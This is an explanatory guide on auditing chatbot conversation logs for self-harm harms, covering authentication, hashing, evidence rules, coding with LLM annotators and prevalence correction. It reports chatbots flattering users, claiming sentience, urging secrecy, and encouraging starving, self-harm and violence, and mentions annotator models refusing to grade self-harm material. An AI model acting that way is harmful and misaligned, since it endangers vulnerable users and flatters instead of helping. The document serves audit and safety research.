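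Agent transcripts carry a further risk, since an agent that can write to its own log can falsify it.

### Checks on a record

The best check is to compare the user's copy with the provider's. The user and the provider usually have opposing interests, so neither can count on the other to forge a matching record. The auditor compares the copies message by message and investigates every difference. Many differences have innocent causes, such as a server recording times in Coordinated Universal Time while a phone shows local time, or the user deleting or regenerating a reply.

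The provider's copy may be incomplete too. In the copyright litigation over ChatGPT, the sample of 20 million logs left out temporary and deleted chats, as the law firm Anderson Kill notes. The regulator can test for gaps with the complaints it has received. Suppose it has 300 complaints that each identify a conversation, and its sample of 200,000 conversations is 1% of the provider's total. It should expect the sample to include only about three of the 300, which is too few for the test. It should instead ask the provider for the server copies of all 300. If 40 no longer exist, the provider has to explain whether users deleted them, a routine retention period expired or an employee removed them.

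Timestamps can expose a careless forgery. For example, a reply may be dated before the message it answers, or a conversation dated March may mention a model released in June. Image files may also record the device and the time of a screenshot. But messaging apps often remove this metadata and a forger can change it, so missing metadata is weak evidence of forgery and intact metadata is weak evidence of authenticity.

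Events outside the log are harder to forge. In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a software engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her to stop her seizure medication without telling her doctors. According to NDTV Profit's *ChatGPT Death Lawsuit*, The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages between her and the chatbot. An auditor could compare those messages with her medical records. The complaint describes an appointment on 29 January, a blood test that she refused, and a post-mortem drug level about a fifth of the therapeutic minimum. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that she took her last dose around 10 February, at the end of a plan lasting roughly 25 days, so the log should contain the plan by mid-January.

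Matching dates would make it unlikely that Wan's whole log was forged, but they would not show who first suggested stopping the drug or that each quoted reply is genuine. The parties need the server copy to establish those points. OpenAI said that the model she used had since been discontinued. The model has been unavailable in the consumer app since 13 February, so nobody can repeat the conversation there.

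### Custody, hashes and signatures

Someone could change a file during the audit, or be accused of changing it. To guard against both, the auditor keeps a chain of custody, which is a log of who collected the file, when and how, and everyone who has held it since. The auditor also works on a copy and leaves the original untouched.

A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, makes later changes to the file detectable. The common SHA-256 algorithm gives one of $2^{256}$ possible values, and changing a single letter in the file gives a completely different one. If the hash taken at collection matches the hash of the file produced in court, the file has not changed since it was collected.

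A hash can reveal only changes made to a record after the hash was calculated. If a user falsifies an export on Monday and the auditor hashes it on Tuesday, the falsified version will pass every later hash check.

A digital signature can show that an export is authentic, though the export may still omit conversations. The provider signs the file with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the provider issued exactly that file. Exports from ChatGPT and Claude have not normally come with such a signature.

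Providers can also chain their log entries together. If $m_i$ is the $i$-th entry and $H$ is the hash function, each entry gets the value

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, m_i),$$

where $\|$ means joining the two pieces of data. Removing entry 500 then changes the value of every later entry. The company could still delete it and recalculate the rest, unless it had already given a later value to someone outside. A provider that sent the regulator its latest hash every night could not quietly rewrite last month's log. It could still have logged something false in the first place.

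### Authentication in US courts

Malkin writes that no established rules standardise when AI records are admissible. No rule is specific to chatbot logs, but the ordinary rules for electronic evidence apply to them. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that an item is what the party claims it is. The user can testify that the conversation took place. The party can also point to distinctive contents, such as facts only the user knew, or show that the system that produced the record works accurately.

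Since 2017, Federal Rule of Evidence 902 has let a qualified person authenticate some electronic records by certificate instead of live testimony. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process, and Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. To certify a copy, the qualified person typically compares its hash with the original's. The opposing side gets notice and can dispute the certificate.

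An authenticated log may still be incomplete. Under Rule 106, if one party introduces an excerpt, the other can ask the court to admit other parts that in fairness should be considered with it. State courts apply their own rules, though Kentucky's version of Rule 901 is close to the federal one.

### Kentucky's transcripts

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued the company behind Character.AI in January 2026, with many of the allegations blacked out. He released the full complaint on 7 October. It quotes replies from 2025 in which one chatbot told a user unhappy with their appearance to starve for a week or two, and another encouraged a user who was thinking of cutting themselves. A Reuters report in The Indian Express noted that it was unclear under what circumstances the chats were produced. Coleman alleges that at least some of the users were children, but does not give everyone's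 age.

In January the company told reporters that it was reviewing the allegations and that user safety was its highest priority, according to WKMS's *Kentucky AG’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026). It also said it had stopped under-18s in the United States from having open-ended chats. It did not immediately respond to Reuters in October.

The complaint mixes records from very different sources. It reproduces screenshots from families' lawsuits and describes a reporter's test of a "pro-anorexia" character, using an account with a declared age of 16. It identifies the people who received the replies about starving and cutting only as users. The complaint also cites a March 2025 email in which a user told the help centre that a chatbot had suggested jumping off a bridge. The email is good evidence that the company received a report, but the server log would be better evidence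 of what the chatbot wrote.

It matters whether the unnamed users were real customers or testers. Campaigners at ParentsTogether Action (2025) collected harmful replies through "avatar child" accounts run by researchers. Such a transcript can prove that the chatbot sent a reply to an account presented as a child's, but not that any child received it. Kentucky is asking for up to $2,000 per wilful violation, so the court may have to consider the transcripts one by one. To interpret each, it would need the character's definition, the preceding messages, any edits and the account's history.

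Retesting the chatbot now can't fill these gaps, because it may have changed. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce the behaviour and failed, but the company had added safeguards since 2025. The company may also change the chatbot after journalists ask about it. Futurism reporters saw Character.AI's suicide-hotline notice only three times in 16 early test conversations, and it seemed to appear more often after they contacted the company.

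Kentucky's quotations are still serious evidence. If the state obtained them from the company's own files, forgery is unlikely and the main uncertainty is their context. That source might also explain the initial redactions. A transcript supplied by an anonymous user would need much more checking.

### When the provider has the full log

A family may know that its evidence is incomplete but be unable to get the rest. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Her estate sued OpenAI that December, relying on conversations he had posted on social media. Fortune (2025) reported that the public chats contained no specific discussion of Soelberg killing himself or his mother, and that the estate said OpenAI had declined to provide the full history.

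According to Dataconomy's *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT drove man to murder his mother and kill himself* (2025), the estate says OpenAI cited a separate confidentiality agreement to justify its refusal. In a press statement printed in Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025), OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking, promised to review the filings and described work on recognising distress, but did not address the missing logs.

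There is a reasonable case for some caution, because Adams's estate was asking for another person's private chats. Soelberg's own estate brought a separate federal suit, which a judge allowed to proceed in April 2026, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025). But a court can protect privacy by limiting who reads the logs, without leaving one side with only the other side's account of them.

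The public posts can support the claim that ChatGPT endorsed particular delusions, but because Soelberg chose what to post, they can't support the estate's broader claim that it never gave him a sensible answer. We also can't tell what the other conversations contain from OpenAI's refusal to release them. They may include warnings that would help OpenAI's case or discussions of violence that would hurt it.

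### A checklist for sorting records

A record's overall grade is the lowest it receives on any row below. The parent's two-message screenshot is unusable as proof of encouragement until someone recovers the messages around it. Kentucky's transcripts are usable with caveats at best until the state explains where they came from. An auditor should keep unusable records as leads, because a matching server copy can raise their grade.

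| Check | Usable for occurrence | Usable with caveats | Unusable for now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did it come from? | The server log, or a user's copy that matches it | A known account, with support from outside events but no server copy | Nobody can identify the account or the person who captured it |
| Has anyone changed it? | The hash matches and the custody log is complete | Custody has gaps, but nothing suggests a change | The copies or dates conflict and nobody can explain why |
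| Is the context there? | The full conversation, system prompt, character definition and any memory used | The surrounding messages make the meaning clear, but hidden items are missing | The meaning depends on messages that are missing |
| Who wrote the words? | The provider's edit history shows that the system generated the reply | No sign of editing, but no edit history either | A person wrote or altered the reply |
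| Who was the user? | A confirmed customer, or a tester whom the audit labels as one | The auditor can't tell a customer from a tester | The claim is about children, and nothing indicates the user's age |
| Which system was it? | The log gives the date and model version | The product is known, but the version is not | Nobody can tell which product produced the reply |

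## Defining the harm and coding the conversations

Once the regulator trusts its records, it has to define the harm it is looking for. Two people reading the same fifty conversations may disagree about which replies encourage self-harm. One might count a reply that calls it understandable to find relief in cutting, while the other counts only replies that urge the user to cut. Unless they agree on a definition beforehand, they will report different but defensible rates from the same records.

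### Which standard to use

An auditor can judge a reply against the law, clinical guidance or the provider's own rules, and these may disagree.

Laws usually govern what a company does and seldom specify which sentences are harmful. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to maintain a protocol to prevent their chatbots from producing suicide or self-harm content. One bad reply doesn't prove that a company had no protocol, but several hundred would suggest that its protocol didn't work. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general demanded that chatbot developers reduce the harm from "sycophantic and delusional outputs" (sycophancy is flattery or excessive agreement). An auditor would still have to define that phrase clearly enough for a reader to recognise such outputs in a message.

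Auditors can come closer to judging the words themselves by using clinical guidance. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They note that talking about suicidal thoughts and acknowledging the feelings behind them can help patients, whereas indulging in fantasies of suicide may make matters worse. By that standard, a chatbot that answers "that sounds exhausting" has done nothing wrong, and an auditor who flagged every reply about the user's pain would count good replies as bad. But clinicians adapt what they say to patients they know, and a chatbot may have very little information about the user.

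A company's own rules are the easiest standard to hold it to, because it can hardly call them unreasonable. Moore and colleagues note that many model specifications, in which companies set out how their models should behave, now call for discouraging self-harm and directing users to crisis services. But a company with vague rules will rarely break them, so the regulator should probably base its main definition on clinical guidance and record separately whether a reply also broke the provider's rules.

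### Messages, conversations or users

The auditor also has to choose what to count. Suppose again that 1,000 of the regulator's 200,000 conversations contain a disclosure of self-harm, and that the chatbot encouraged self-harm in 12 of them. Suppose also that the chatbot sent 25,000 messages in those 1,000 conversations, 40 of which encouraged self-harm. The company could truthfully report 0.16% of those messages, or 0.006% of all conversations. A campaigner could report 1.2% of the conversations in which users disclosed self-harm. The campaigner's figure fits the allegation best, because the allegation concerns what happens to people who disclose.

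None of these figures is the share of users affected, because a random sample of conversations is far more likely to include someone who chats every night than someone who tried the app twice.

The measured rate of a behavior also depends on how it is averaged. One of Moore and colleagues' 19 users supplied 121,415 of the 391,562 messages, nearly a third, while another supplied only 125. Moore and colleagues average the users' individual rates, so these two people count equally. For the average user, 9.1% of the chatbot's messages expressed romantic interest. Across all users, 45,086 chatbot messages did, which is roughly 23% of the chatbot messages if chatbots sent about half of the total.

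People also confuse units when they retell a study. In one study, 19 people had 4,761 conversations, the longest of which ran to 5,067 messages. Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) describes the data as transcripts of "19 real conversations".

### Harms that depend on the user

Some harmful replies are easy to recognize, such as giving a suicidal user a method. A reply like "You don't need anyone else" is harder to judge, because one user might take it as a joke and a lonely teenager might take it as a reason to stop seeing friends. The log records the reply but contains at most hints of how the user took it.

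Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, argues that existing audits often miss harms of this sort. Cha is concerned with "experiential harms", which users can identify themselves and report feeling bad about, in systems that adapt to each user. According to Cha, many audits wrongly assume that:

- auditors can specify harms outside real use, when test prompts sent to a model with no memory may miss behaviour that emerges only as the model adapts to someone
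- members of a group agree about what is harmful, when two people of the same race or gender may read one reply quite differently
- harms stay the same, when a user who once liked getting recommendations for food from their own culture may come to see them as stereotyping

Cha doesn't think better personalisation would solve this, because users whose views differ from the system's defaults would have to correct it more often and reveal more about themselves to do so. Cha would let users mark a reply as harmful when it happens, explain why if they wish, and see how others have described similar replies. An auditor would treat these marks as the user's interpretation, not as the correct label.

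The first criticism applies mainly to simulated tests, but the regulator's records come from real use. The other two apply to the regulator because it is about to use one definition for every user and every month in its sample.

Cha's argument is much weaker for harms that most people agree on, and Cha sets aside "non-negotiable" harms such as slurs and overt abuse. Encouraging self-harm surely belongs with them. The regulator doesn't need to know whether a fifteen-year-old felt bad about a message telling them to keep cutting. Bad feelings are also an unreliable test of harm. One of Moore and colleagues' participants came to believe that they had invented faster-than-light travel, and the chatbot compared them to Einstein. Such a user may enjoy the conversations and call them harmful only months later. This supports Cha's point that users reinterpret what happened to them, but it also means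 that an audit based on users' reports at the time would miss some serious harm.

Even for self-harm, people disagree about borderline cases, which may include a chatbot that explains how to clean a wound or one that comforts a fictional character who cuts. The regulator can define the clear cases in advance, give the disputed ones a separate code, and report the total with and without them.

Somebody has to ask users about harms that depend on interpretation. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had become detached from reality while using chatbots. Many had also given Moore and colleagues their logs, and their accounts matched. A regulator that can't contact the people in its sample should limit its findings to what the chatbot wrote.

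### Coding step by step

A codebook is a list of the behaviours to mark, with a definition and examples of each. People code a sample of the conversations by hand, and a language model, called an LLM annotator, applies the same codebook to the rest. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) divides this kind of work into seven steps: define the purpose, organise the records in a database, explore them, refine the question, build an automated detector, validate it and use the results. The paper's running example is a test of AI agents, but the order also suits a chatbot audit.

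The regulator's team should start by reading conversations. If one in 200 contains a disclosure, a random sample of 300 will include only one or two, so the team also has to search for likely cases. Dubois and colleagues recommend oversampling rare but important cases, but when they searched for agents' refusals using words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", they missed refusals phrased in other ways. The regulator would do better to have a language model flag anything that might concern self-harm. The team should then read a few hundred flagged conversations alongside the random ones.

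Next, the team drafts the codebook. Dubois and colleagues advise including everything that affects a judgement, with examples that fit each code and examples that don't. A first draft for the companion chatbot might contain these codes:

| Code | Whose message | Count | Don't count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | User's | Past, present or planned self-harm, including in slang | Song lyrics, homework, worry about a friend |
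| Encouragement | Chatbot's | Praise for self-harm, methods, or urging the user to continue | Sympathy for the user's feelings, advice on treating a wound |
| Secrecy | Chatbot's | Urging the user to hide self-harm from people who could help | Helping the user choose which adult to tell |
| Referral | Chatbot's | Naming a crisis line or urging the user to contact someone | A general "take care of yourself" |

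A definition written for one study may not suit another, although borrowing a codebook is quicker than writing one. Moore and colleagues' code for suicidal or self-harming users covers present and future intent but excludes the past. Under that rule, "I did it again last night", from the parent's screenshot, would not count as a disclosure. Their code for replies that facilitate self-harm lists, as an example that does not qualify, a chatbot telling a user that nobody can force them to take medication without a court order. That may be reasonable for their purposes, but an auditor of Bowen Wan's chats about stopping her epilepsy drug would need a different rule.

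At least two people, ideally including a clinician, then code the same few hundred messages independently. They shouldn't see the LLM annotator's answers or know what result the regulator expects.

The team runs the LLM annotator on the same messages. According to Dubois and colleagues, a model sometimes performs the task in the transcript instead of grading it, or refuses to assess the material. Refusals are a particular risk with conversations about self-harm, and the team should count them separately instead of recording them as finding no harm. Dubois and colleagues also suggest asking the model for an explanation and the relevant passage along with the grade, so that a person can check whether the passage exists and supports the grade.

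The team then studies every disagreement. The cause may be a mistake by the model, a vague definition or a tired human coder. When Moore and colleagues reviewed their disagreements, they found a message that all three human coders had rejected and the model had accepted, and concluded that the model was perhaps right. The team rewrites the unclear definitions, recodes the earlier messages and repeats the process until the disagreements no longer reveal problems in the codebook.

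Finally, the team tests the codebook and the annotator on messages that nobody used to write the definitions. Dubois and colleagues don't quite do this in their example. Their detector reached 99% accuracy on its validation set, but they noticed that some agents gave up by claiming that a task was impossible. They added this to a definition and checked the revised detector against the same set. An auditor whose findings may end up in court should avoid reusing the set, because a codebook tuned to particular messages will look better on those messages than on others. The new sample also has to include messages that the annotator left unflagged, or the team won't learn what the annotator missed. If the team later switches models, it has to validate the new one too.

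### A study of 19 harmed users

Moore and colleagues followed much of this procedure. They recruited participants between September 2025 and January 2026 through a survey, public announcements and the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally. Some participants had already appeared in prominent news stories, and one had died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

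Five members of the team read samples from every log they had at the time and three logs in full. They began with 53 codes and cut them to 28 over three rounds of human coding and revision. The codes cover sycophancy, romantic or friendly attachment, delusions, mental health, and self-harm or violence. Each code applies to either the user's messages or the chatbot's, and comes with examples that fit it and examples that don't.

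Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, then coded all 391,562 messages. For each code, it read a message and the three before it, then scored how well the message matched the code from 0 to 10. Moore and colleagues counted most codes as present at a score of 7 or more. For self-harm, violence and a few others, they required at least 9, which reduces false alarms but misses more real cases.

To check the model, three of the paper's authors each coded 560 messages without seeing the model's answers. For each code, the sample included 10 messages that the model had flagged and 10 random ones. The model matched the majority of the three on 77.9% of the messages.

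That percentage is hard to interpret, because two coders who answered at random would also agree on many messages. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of messages on which the two coders agree. The term $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, if each gave the same number of yeses and noes as before but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Moore and colleagues' counts were:

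| | Human majority: yes | Human majority: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: yes | 183 | 116 | 299 |
| Model: no | 8 | 253 | 261 |
| Total | 191 | 369 | 560 |

The observed agreement is $(183 + 253)/560 = 0.779$. By chance, both would answer yes on $(299/560) \times (191/560) = 0.182$ of the messages and no on $(261/560) \times (369/560) = 0.307$, so $p_e$ is 0.489. Kappa is therefore $(0.779 - 0.489)/(1 - 0.489)$, or about 0.57. Moore and colleagues report 0.566.

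Agreement among the three humans was 0.613 on Fleiss' kappa, a similar measure for more than two coders. Moore and colleagues call the two results comparable. The comparison slightly favors the model, because the model was compared with the humans' majority vote, which is less affected by individual coders' mistakes.

The results look worse for the 280 random messages alone. The model's accuracy rises to 87.1%, but an annotator that never flagged anything would have scored 91.1%, because the humans found the behaviour in only 25 of the messages. Kappa falls to 0.448. The model found 19 of those 25 cases, but 30 of its 49 flags were wrong. An auditor can use these error rates to correct a total only if they come from randomly chosen messages.

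Averages across 28 codes also hide large differences. The model and the humans agreed closely on whether users expressed isolation (0.90) and hardly at all on whether the chatbot expressed friendship (0.03). Of the 10 messages that the model flagged as facilitating self-harm, the human majority upheld three. The humans also had trouble agreeing with each other on that code, with a kappa of only 0.48, compared with 0.93 for whether the chatbot discouraged self-harm. Each of these figures is based on just 20 messages, so the regulator shouldn't rely on the exact values, but it should still expect its most important code to be one of the hardest to apply.

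Because suicidal and violent thoughts are serious, two members of the team checked every user message that the model had flagged for either. They upheld 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts (85.2%) and 82 of 133 for violent thoughts (61.7%). This check removed the false alarms but could not recover disclosures that the model had missed.

### What the logs contained

The chatbots often flattered their users, attributing grand significance to them or their ideas in 37.5% of chatbot messages. More than 45% of all messages, from users and chatbots together, showed signs of delusion. Every user treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and in all but one of the logs the chatbot claimed to have feelings or implied that it was sentient. Romantic messages tended to come before longer stretches of conversation, although that doesn't show that the romance prolonged them.

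Moore and colleagues also looked at the three messages that followed each disclosure of suicidal or violent thoughts:

| What the chatbot did | After suicidal thoughts (69 messages) | After violent thoughts (82 messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the act | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated it | 9.9% | 33.3% |

A chatbot could do more than one of these, so the columns don't add up to 100%. The percentages are slightly smoothed by adding the equivalent of two extra cases to each group. Undoing the smoothing suggests that the annotator found encouragement after about 7 of the 69 suicidal messages and 28 of the 82 violent ones.

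The paper's rate for encouraging violence is 17% in the results section, but a third in the introduction and 33.3% in a figure. None of the tables gives this rate. Moore and colleagues' web page summarising the study also gives 33.3% for encouraging violence, and 16.7% for discouraging it, so the 17% is probably the rate for discouraging violence, reported by mistake.

Even the 33.3% is uncertain. Moore and colleagues report checking all the flagged disclosures by hand, but not all the replies that followed. In the validation sample, the human majority agreed with only three of the model's 10 flags for facilitating violence. At that rate, only eight or nine of the 28 cases would hold up. The true number may well be higher, since a flag is more likely to be right when the user has just talked about killing someone. Reading the 28 replies could settle the question.

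In at least one case, a chatbot clearly encouraged violence. When a user threatened to kill people at an AI company, the chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect his AI girlfriend and then, if he still wanted to, take revenge with her beside him. But only two of the 19 users sent five or more messages expressing violent thoughts, and only three sent five or more expressing suicidal ones, so the percentages may largely describe how chatbots treated a handful of people.

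The paper also says in one place that all 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot, and in another that 15 did. The frequency table shows that 15 is the number of users with at least five such messages. The count of 19 may include anyone with a single such message, though no table confirms this. Fifteen is the safer figure, because one wrong flag could add a user to the higher count, and the human majority rejected three of the 12 messages that the model had flagged for this code. The introduction also puts sycophancy at more than 80% of chatbot messages, while the caption of the figure it cites gives more than 70%. A regulator can avoid such confusion by publishing the counts behind every percentage.

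### What a sample of harmed users cannot show

Moore and colleagues used donated logs, which can't show how common a harm is. They also left out logs without signs of delusion, which is why all the remaining ones contained delusions.

The study also has no comparison group. If chatbots flatter contented users just as often, we could learn nothing about who comes to harm from finding sycophancy in 70% of messages. Moore and colleagues say that many of their codes also fit ordinary conversations and that nobody should use the codebook to sort delusional chats from others. They had no diagnoses or other medical outcomes to compare with the logs, and too little data to tell whether GPT-5 behaved differently from GPT-4o, the older model behind most of the chats. Only four participants gave their age, and all four were at least 30, so the findings may not apply to teenagers.

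The regulator can use the study as evidence that a chatbot sometimes encourages users in crisis, and as a warning about its own annotator. It shouldn't compare its 1.2% with Moore and colleagues' 9.9%.

### Where coding goes wrong

Role-play is probably the hardest problem. Moore and colleagues revised their instructions many times to help the annotator separate it from what users sincerely meant. Their rule for suicidal thoughts excludes song lyrics and their rule for violent thoughts excludes fiction, but one of their participants started by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters. Such a log may have no single message where the fiction ends. The annotator saw only three earlier messages, so if a user had set up a story forty messages before, as in one version of the parent's screenshot, the annotator would have classified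 the chatbot's reply as sincere. The regulator should give its annotator the start of the conversation and any character instructions. It should also give fiction its own code instead of excluding it, so that it can count harms with or without those cases.

Euphemisms hide disclosures from annotators as well as from keyword searches. Dubois and colleagues give the example of users writing "unalive" for "kill", and other such terms change quickly. Ordinary words can also have a special meaning. Moore and colleagues' codebook includes a reply telling a user that they had saved themselves by relapsing, with a note that relapsing isn't clearly self-harm. In a conversation with someone who cuts, the same reply could be praise for cutting. People who work with young users can help keep the list of terms current, and reading unflagged conversations will turn up terms it lacks.

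An annotator that judges one message at a time can also miss harm that builds up slowly. Over a month, a companion chatbot might tell a teenager that their friends are jealous, that their mother wouldn't understand and that it will always be there. No single reply encourages self-harm, but together they could leave the teenager with nobody else to confide in. Giving the annotator the whole history may not work, because language models tend to overlook material in the middle of long texts. The team could instead add codes for milder behavior, such as secrecy and criticism of friends, and have a person read each user's flagged messages in date order.

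A random sample of conversations rarely includes any user's full history. Before drawing conclusions about gradual harm, the regulator should therefore ask the provider for the complete histories of a few dozen users, chosen at random from those who disclosed self-harm.

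## Estimating how common the harm is

For a rare harm, the share of the 200,000 conversations that the LLM annotator flags can easily be ten times the true rate. The regulator can correct this figure, but first it has to decide what its sample represents and which rate it wants to estimate.

### The sample and the denominator

A sampling frame is the list from which an auditor draws a sample. The regulator's frame included only conversations the provider still had in storage, not those users had deleted. Users have more reason to delete chats about self-harm than most other chats, so the measured rate will probably be too low. The regulator should ask how many conversations users deleted in the same period and publish that number beside the rate.

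The regulator also has to choose a denominator. Suppose it counts a conversation as harmful if the user discloses self-harm and the chatbot encourages it, urges secrecy or turns the user against people who could help. Suppose also that 200 of the 200,000 sampled conversations meet this definition, including the 12 with outright encouragement, and that each of the 200 contains two harmful messages. The sample is 1% of the provider's traffic, and 500,000 people used the app during the period.

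| Denominator | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot messages | 400 of 5 million | 0.008% |
| Conversations | 200 of 200,000 | 0.1% |
| Conversations with a disclosure | 200 of 1,000 | 20% |
| Users | 1,000 to 20,000 of 500,000 | 0.2% to 4% |

The range for users comes from scaling up the sample results to the provider's full traffic, which gives about 20,000 harmful conversations. If each involved a different person, the chatbot harmed 4% of its users in this sense. If 1,000 people had 20 such conversations each, it harmed 0.2%. A sample of separate conversations gives little indication of which figure is closer to the truth. To find out, the regulator would need to sample users first and then read conversations from each one's history.

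Social media companies face the same choice. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing site, measures rule-breaking content every day. Pinterest uses the share of views that went to such content, not the share of posts, because a post may have a million views or none. The rates correlate only weakly with confirmed reports from users, which is another reason not to estimate frequency from complaints.

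### When most of the flags are wrong

Suppose the annotator has a sensitivity of 0.90, meaning that it flags 90% of the harmful conversations, and a specificity of 0.99, meaning that it correctly leaves 99% of the harmless ones unflagged. That sounds like a good annotator. It would produce these results:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 1,998 | 2,178 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 197,802 | 197,822 |
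| Total | 200 | 199,800 | 200,000 |

Only 180 of the 2,178 flags are right, so the annotator's precision is about 8%. It wrongly flags only a small share of harmless conversations, but there are 999 harmless conversations for every harmful one. Dobi and colleagues calculate that even with a specificity of 0.999, about half of the flags would be wrong for a harm this rare.

If the auditor knows both error rates, it can work backwards from the flagged share to the true one. Let $\pi$ be the true share of harmful conversations, $p$ the flagged share, $S_e$ the sensitivity and $S_p$ the specificity. The flagged share consists of correct flags and false alarms:

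$$p = S_e\,\pi + (1 - S_p)(1 - \pi)$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{p + S_p - 1}{S_e + S_p - 1}$$

Here $p$ is 2,178/200,000, or 1.089%. The estimate is $(0.01089 + 0.99 - 1)/(0.90 + 0.99 - 1) = 0.00089/0.89$, which equals the true rate of 0.1%.

The correction barely matters when the problem being measured is common. In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, a classifier flagged 26.1% of the add-ons. The classifier's sensitivity (82.5%) and specificity (94.2%) were both lower than those of the regulator's annotator, but the corrected estimate was still 26.5%, because it missed almost as many flawed add-ons as it flagged by mistake.

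When a harm is rare, the accuracy of the correction depends almost entirely on using the right specificity. Suppose the annotator's true specificity is 0.989, but the auditor assumes 0.99. The annotator raises about 2,198 false alarms instead of 1,998, the flagged share rises to 1.189%, and the formula gives 0.21%. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the specificity has doubled the estimate. If the true specificity is 0.991, the estimate falls slightly below zero, which is impossible. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the same correction to compare reviews of scientific papers, sets such results to zero.

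Errors in the sensitivity matter much less. If the annotator really caught 80% of the harmful conversations instead of 90%, the estimate would fall only from 0.1% to 0.089%.

The auditor has to estimate both error rates from conversations that people have coded, and this adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the variance of the corrected estimate that includes it:

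$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\pi}) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\hat{\pi})^2\,\dfrac{S_p(1-S_p)}{m_0} + \hat{\pi}^2\,\dfrac{S_e(1-S_e)}{m_1}}{(S_e + S_p - 1)^2}$$

The sample contains $n$ conversations, and the people checking the annotator have coded $m_0$ harmless and $m_1$ harmful ones. With $m_0 = 2{,}000$ and $m_1 = 100$, the 95% confidence interval around the regulator's 0.1% would run from zero to about 0.6%. Nearly 99% of the variance comes from the specificity term. The checkers would have to code about 38,000 harmless conversations to measure specificity to within 0.1 percentage points.

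Even that assumes specificity is the same for every kind of conversation. The annotator will rarely mistake a chat about homework for encouragement of self-harm, but it may often misread a kind reply to someone in distress. An auditor who measures specificity on a set full of crisis conversations and applies it to ordinary traffic, or the reverse, will get the wrong estimate. Dobi and colleagues avoid this by drawing their validation samples with the same selection probabilities as the main sample.

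Sensitivity must also be measured on the same unit as the flagged share. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language model that judges AI agents handling transactions. The model's measured sensitivity, about 0.2, was for whole patterns of failure, while the flagged share counted single turns of a conversation. The paper therefore treats its corrected rates, three to six times the flagged ones, as a rough illustration. A sensitivity that the regulator measured on single messages would be equally unsuitable for correcting a rate per conversation.

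### Reading the flagged and unflagged conversations

The regulator would do better to read all 2,178 flagged conversations, of which its reviewers would uphold about 180. The error that doubled the earlier estimate would not change this count. If the true specificity were 0.989, the reviewers would have 200 more conversations to read but would still uphold about 180.

Reviewers can also make mistakes. If they upheld 2% of the false alarms, they would add 40 cases to the 180. A second reviewer should therefore read each conversation the first is inclined to uphold, without either seeing the other's decision.

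Reading the flagged conversations doesn't reveal the 20 harmful ones that the annotator missed, so the regulator also reads a random sample of the unflagged conversations. If it reads 3,000, it will probably find no harmful ones, which is still compatible with up to about 200 missed cases among all 197,822. The total would then lie somewhere between 180 and 380, or 0.09% to 0.19% of the sample. If reviewers instead put the same effort into measuring specificity on 5,000 harmless conversations, the interval would run from zero to about 0.4%. Either way, a rate for all of the provider's traffic also has to allow for sampling error, which is about 14% in each direction with 200 cases.

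A purely random search of the unflagged conversations wastes effort on harmless chats, such as those about homework. Pinterest deals with this by giving content that its safety models consider risky a higher chance of selection, then weighting each item to correct for that. The regulator could read one in five of the unflagged conversations that mention distress and one in 100 of the rest, counting each harmful conversation it finds as five or 100 respectively. Dobi and colleagues report that their samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations with this kind of sampling. In their simulations, moderate reliance on the risk scores made the confidence interval about 46% narrower, but heavy reliance made it almost three times as wide as moderate reliance did. Finding one harmful conversation in the group sampled at one in 100 would raise the regulator's estimate from 180 to 280, so an expert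 should check that conversation before anyone publishes the result.

Human review often lowers the initial estimate considerably. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used language models to search 2,977 British police incident logs for signs that people were vulnerable. The estimate for every type of vulnerability fell after adjusting for errors that human reviewers had found, and the uncertainty intervals for the rarer types stayed wide.

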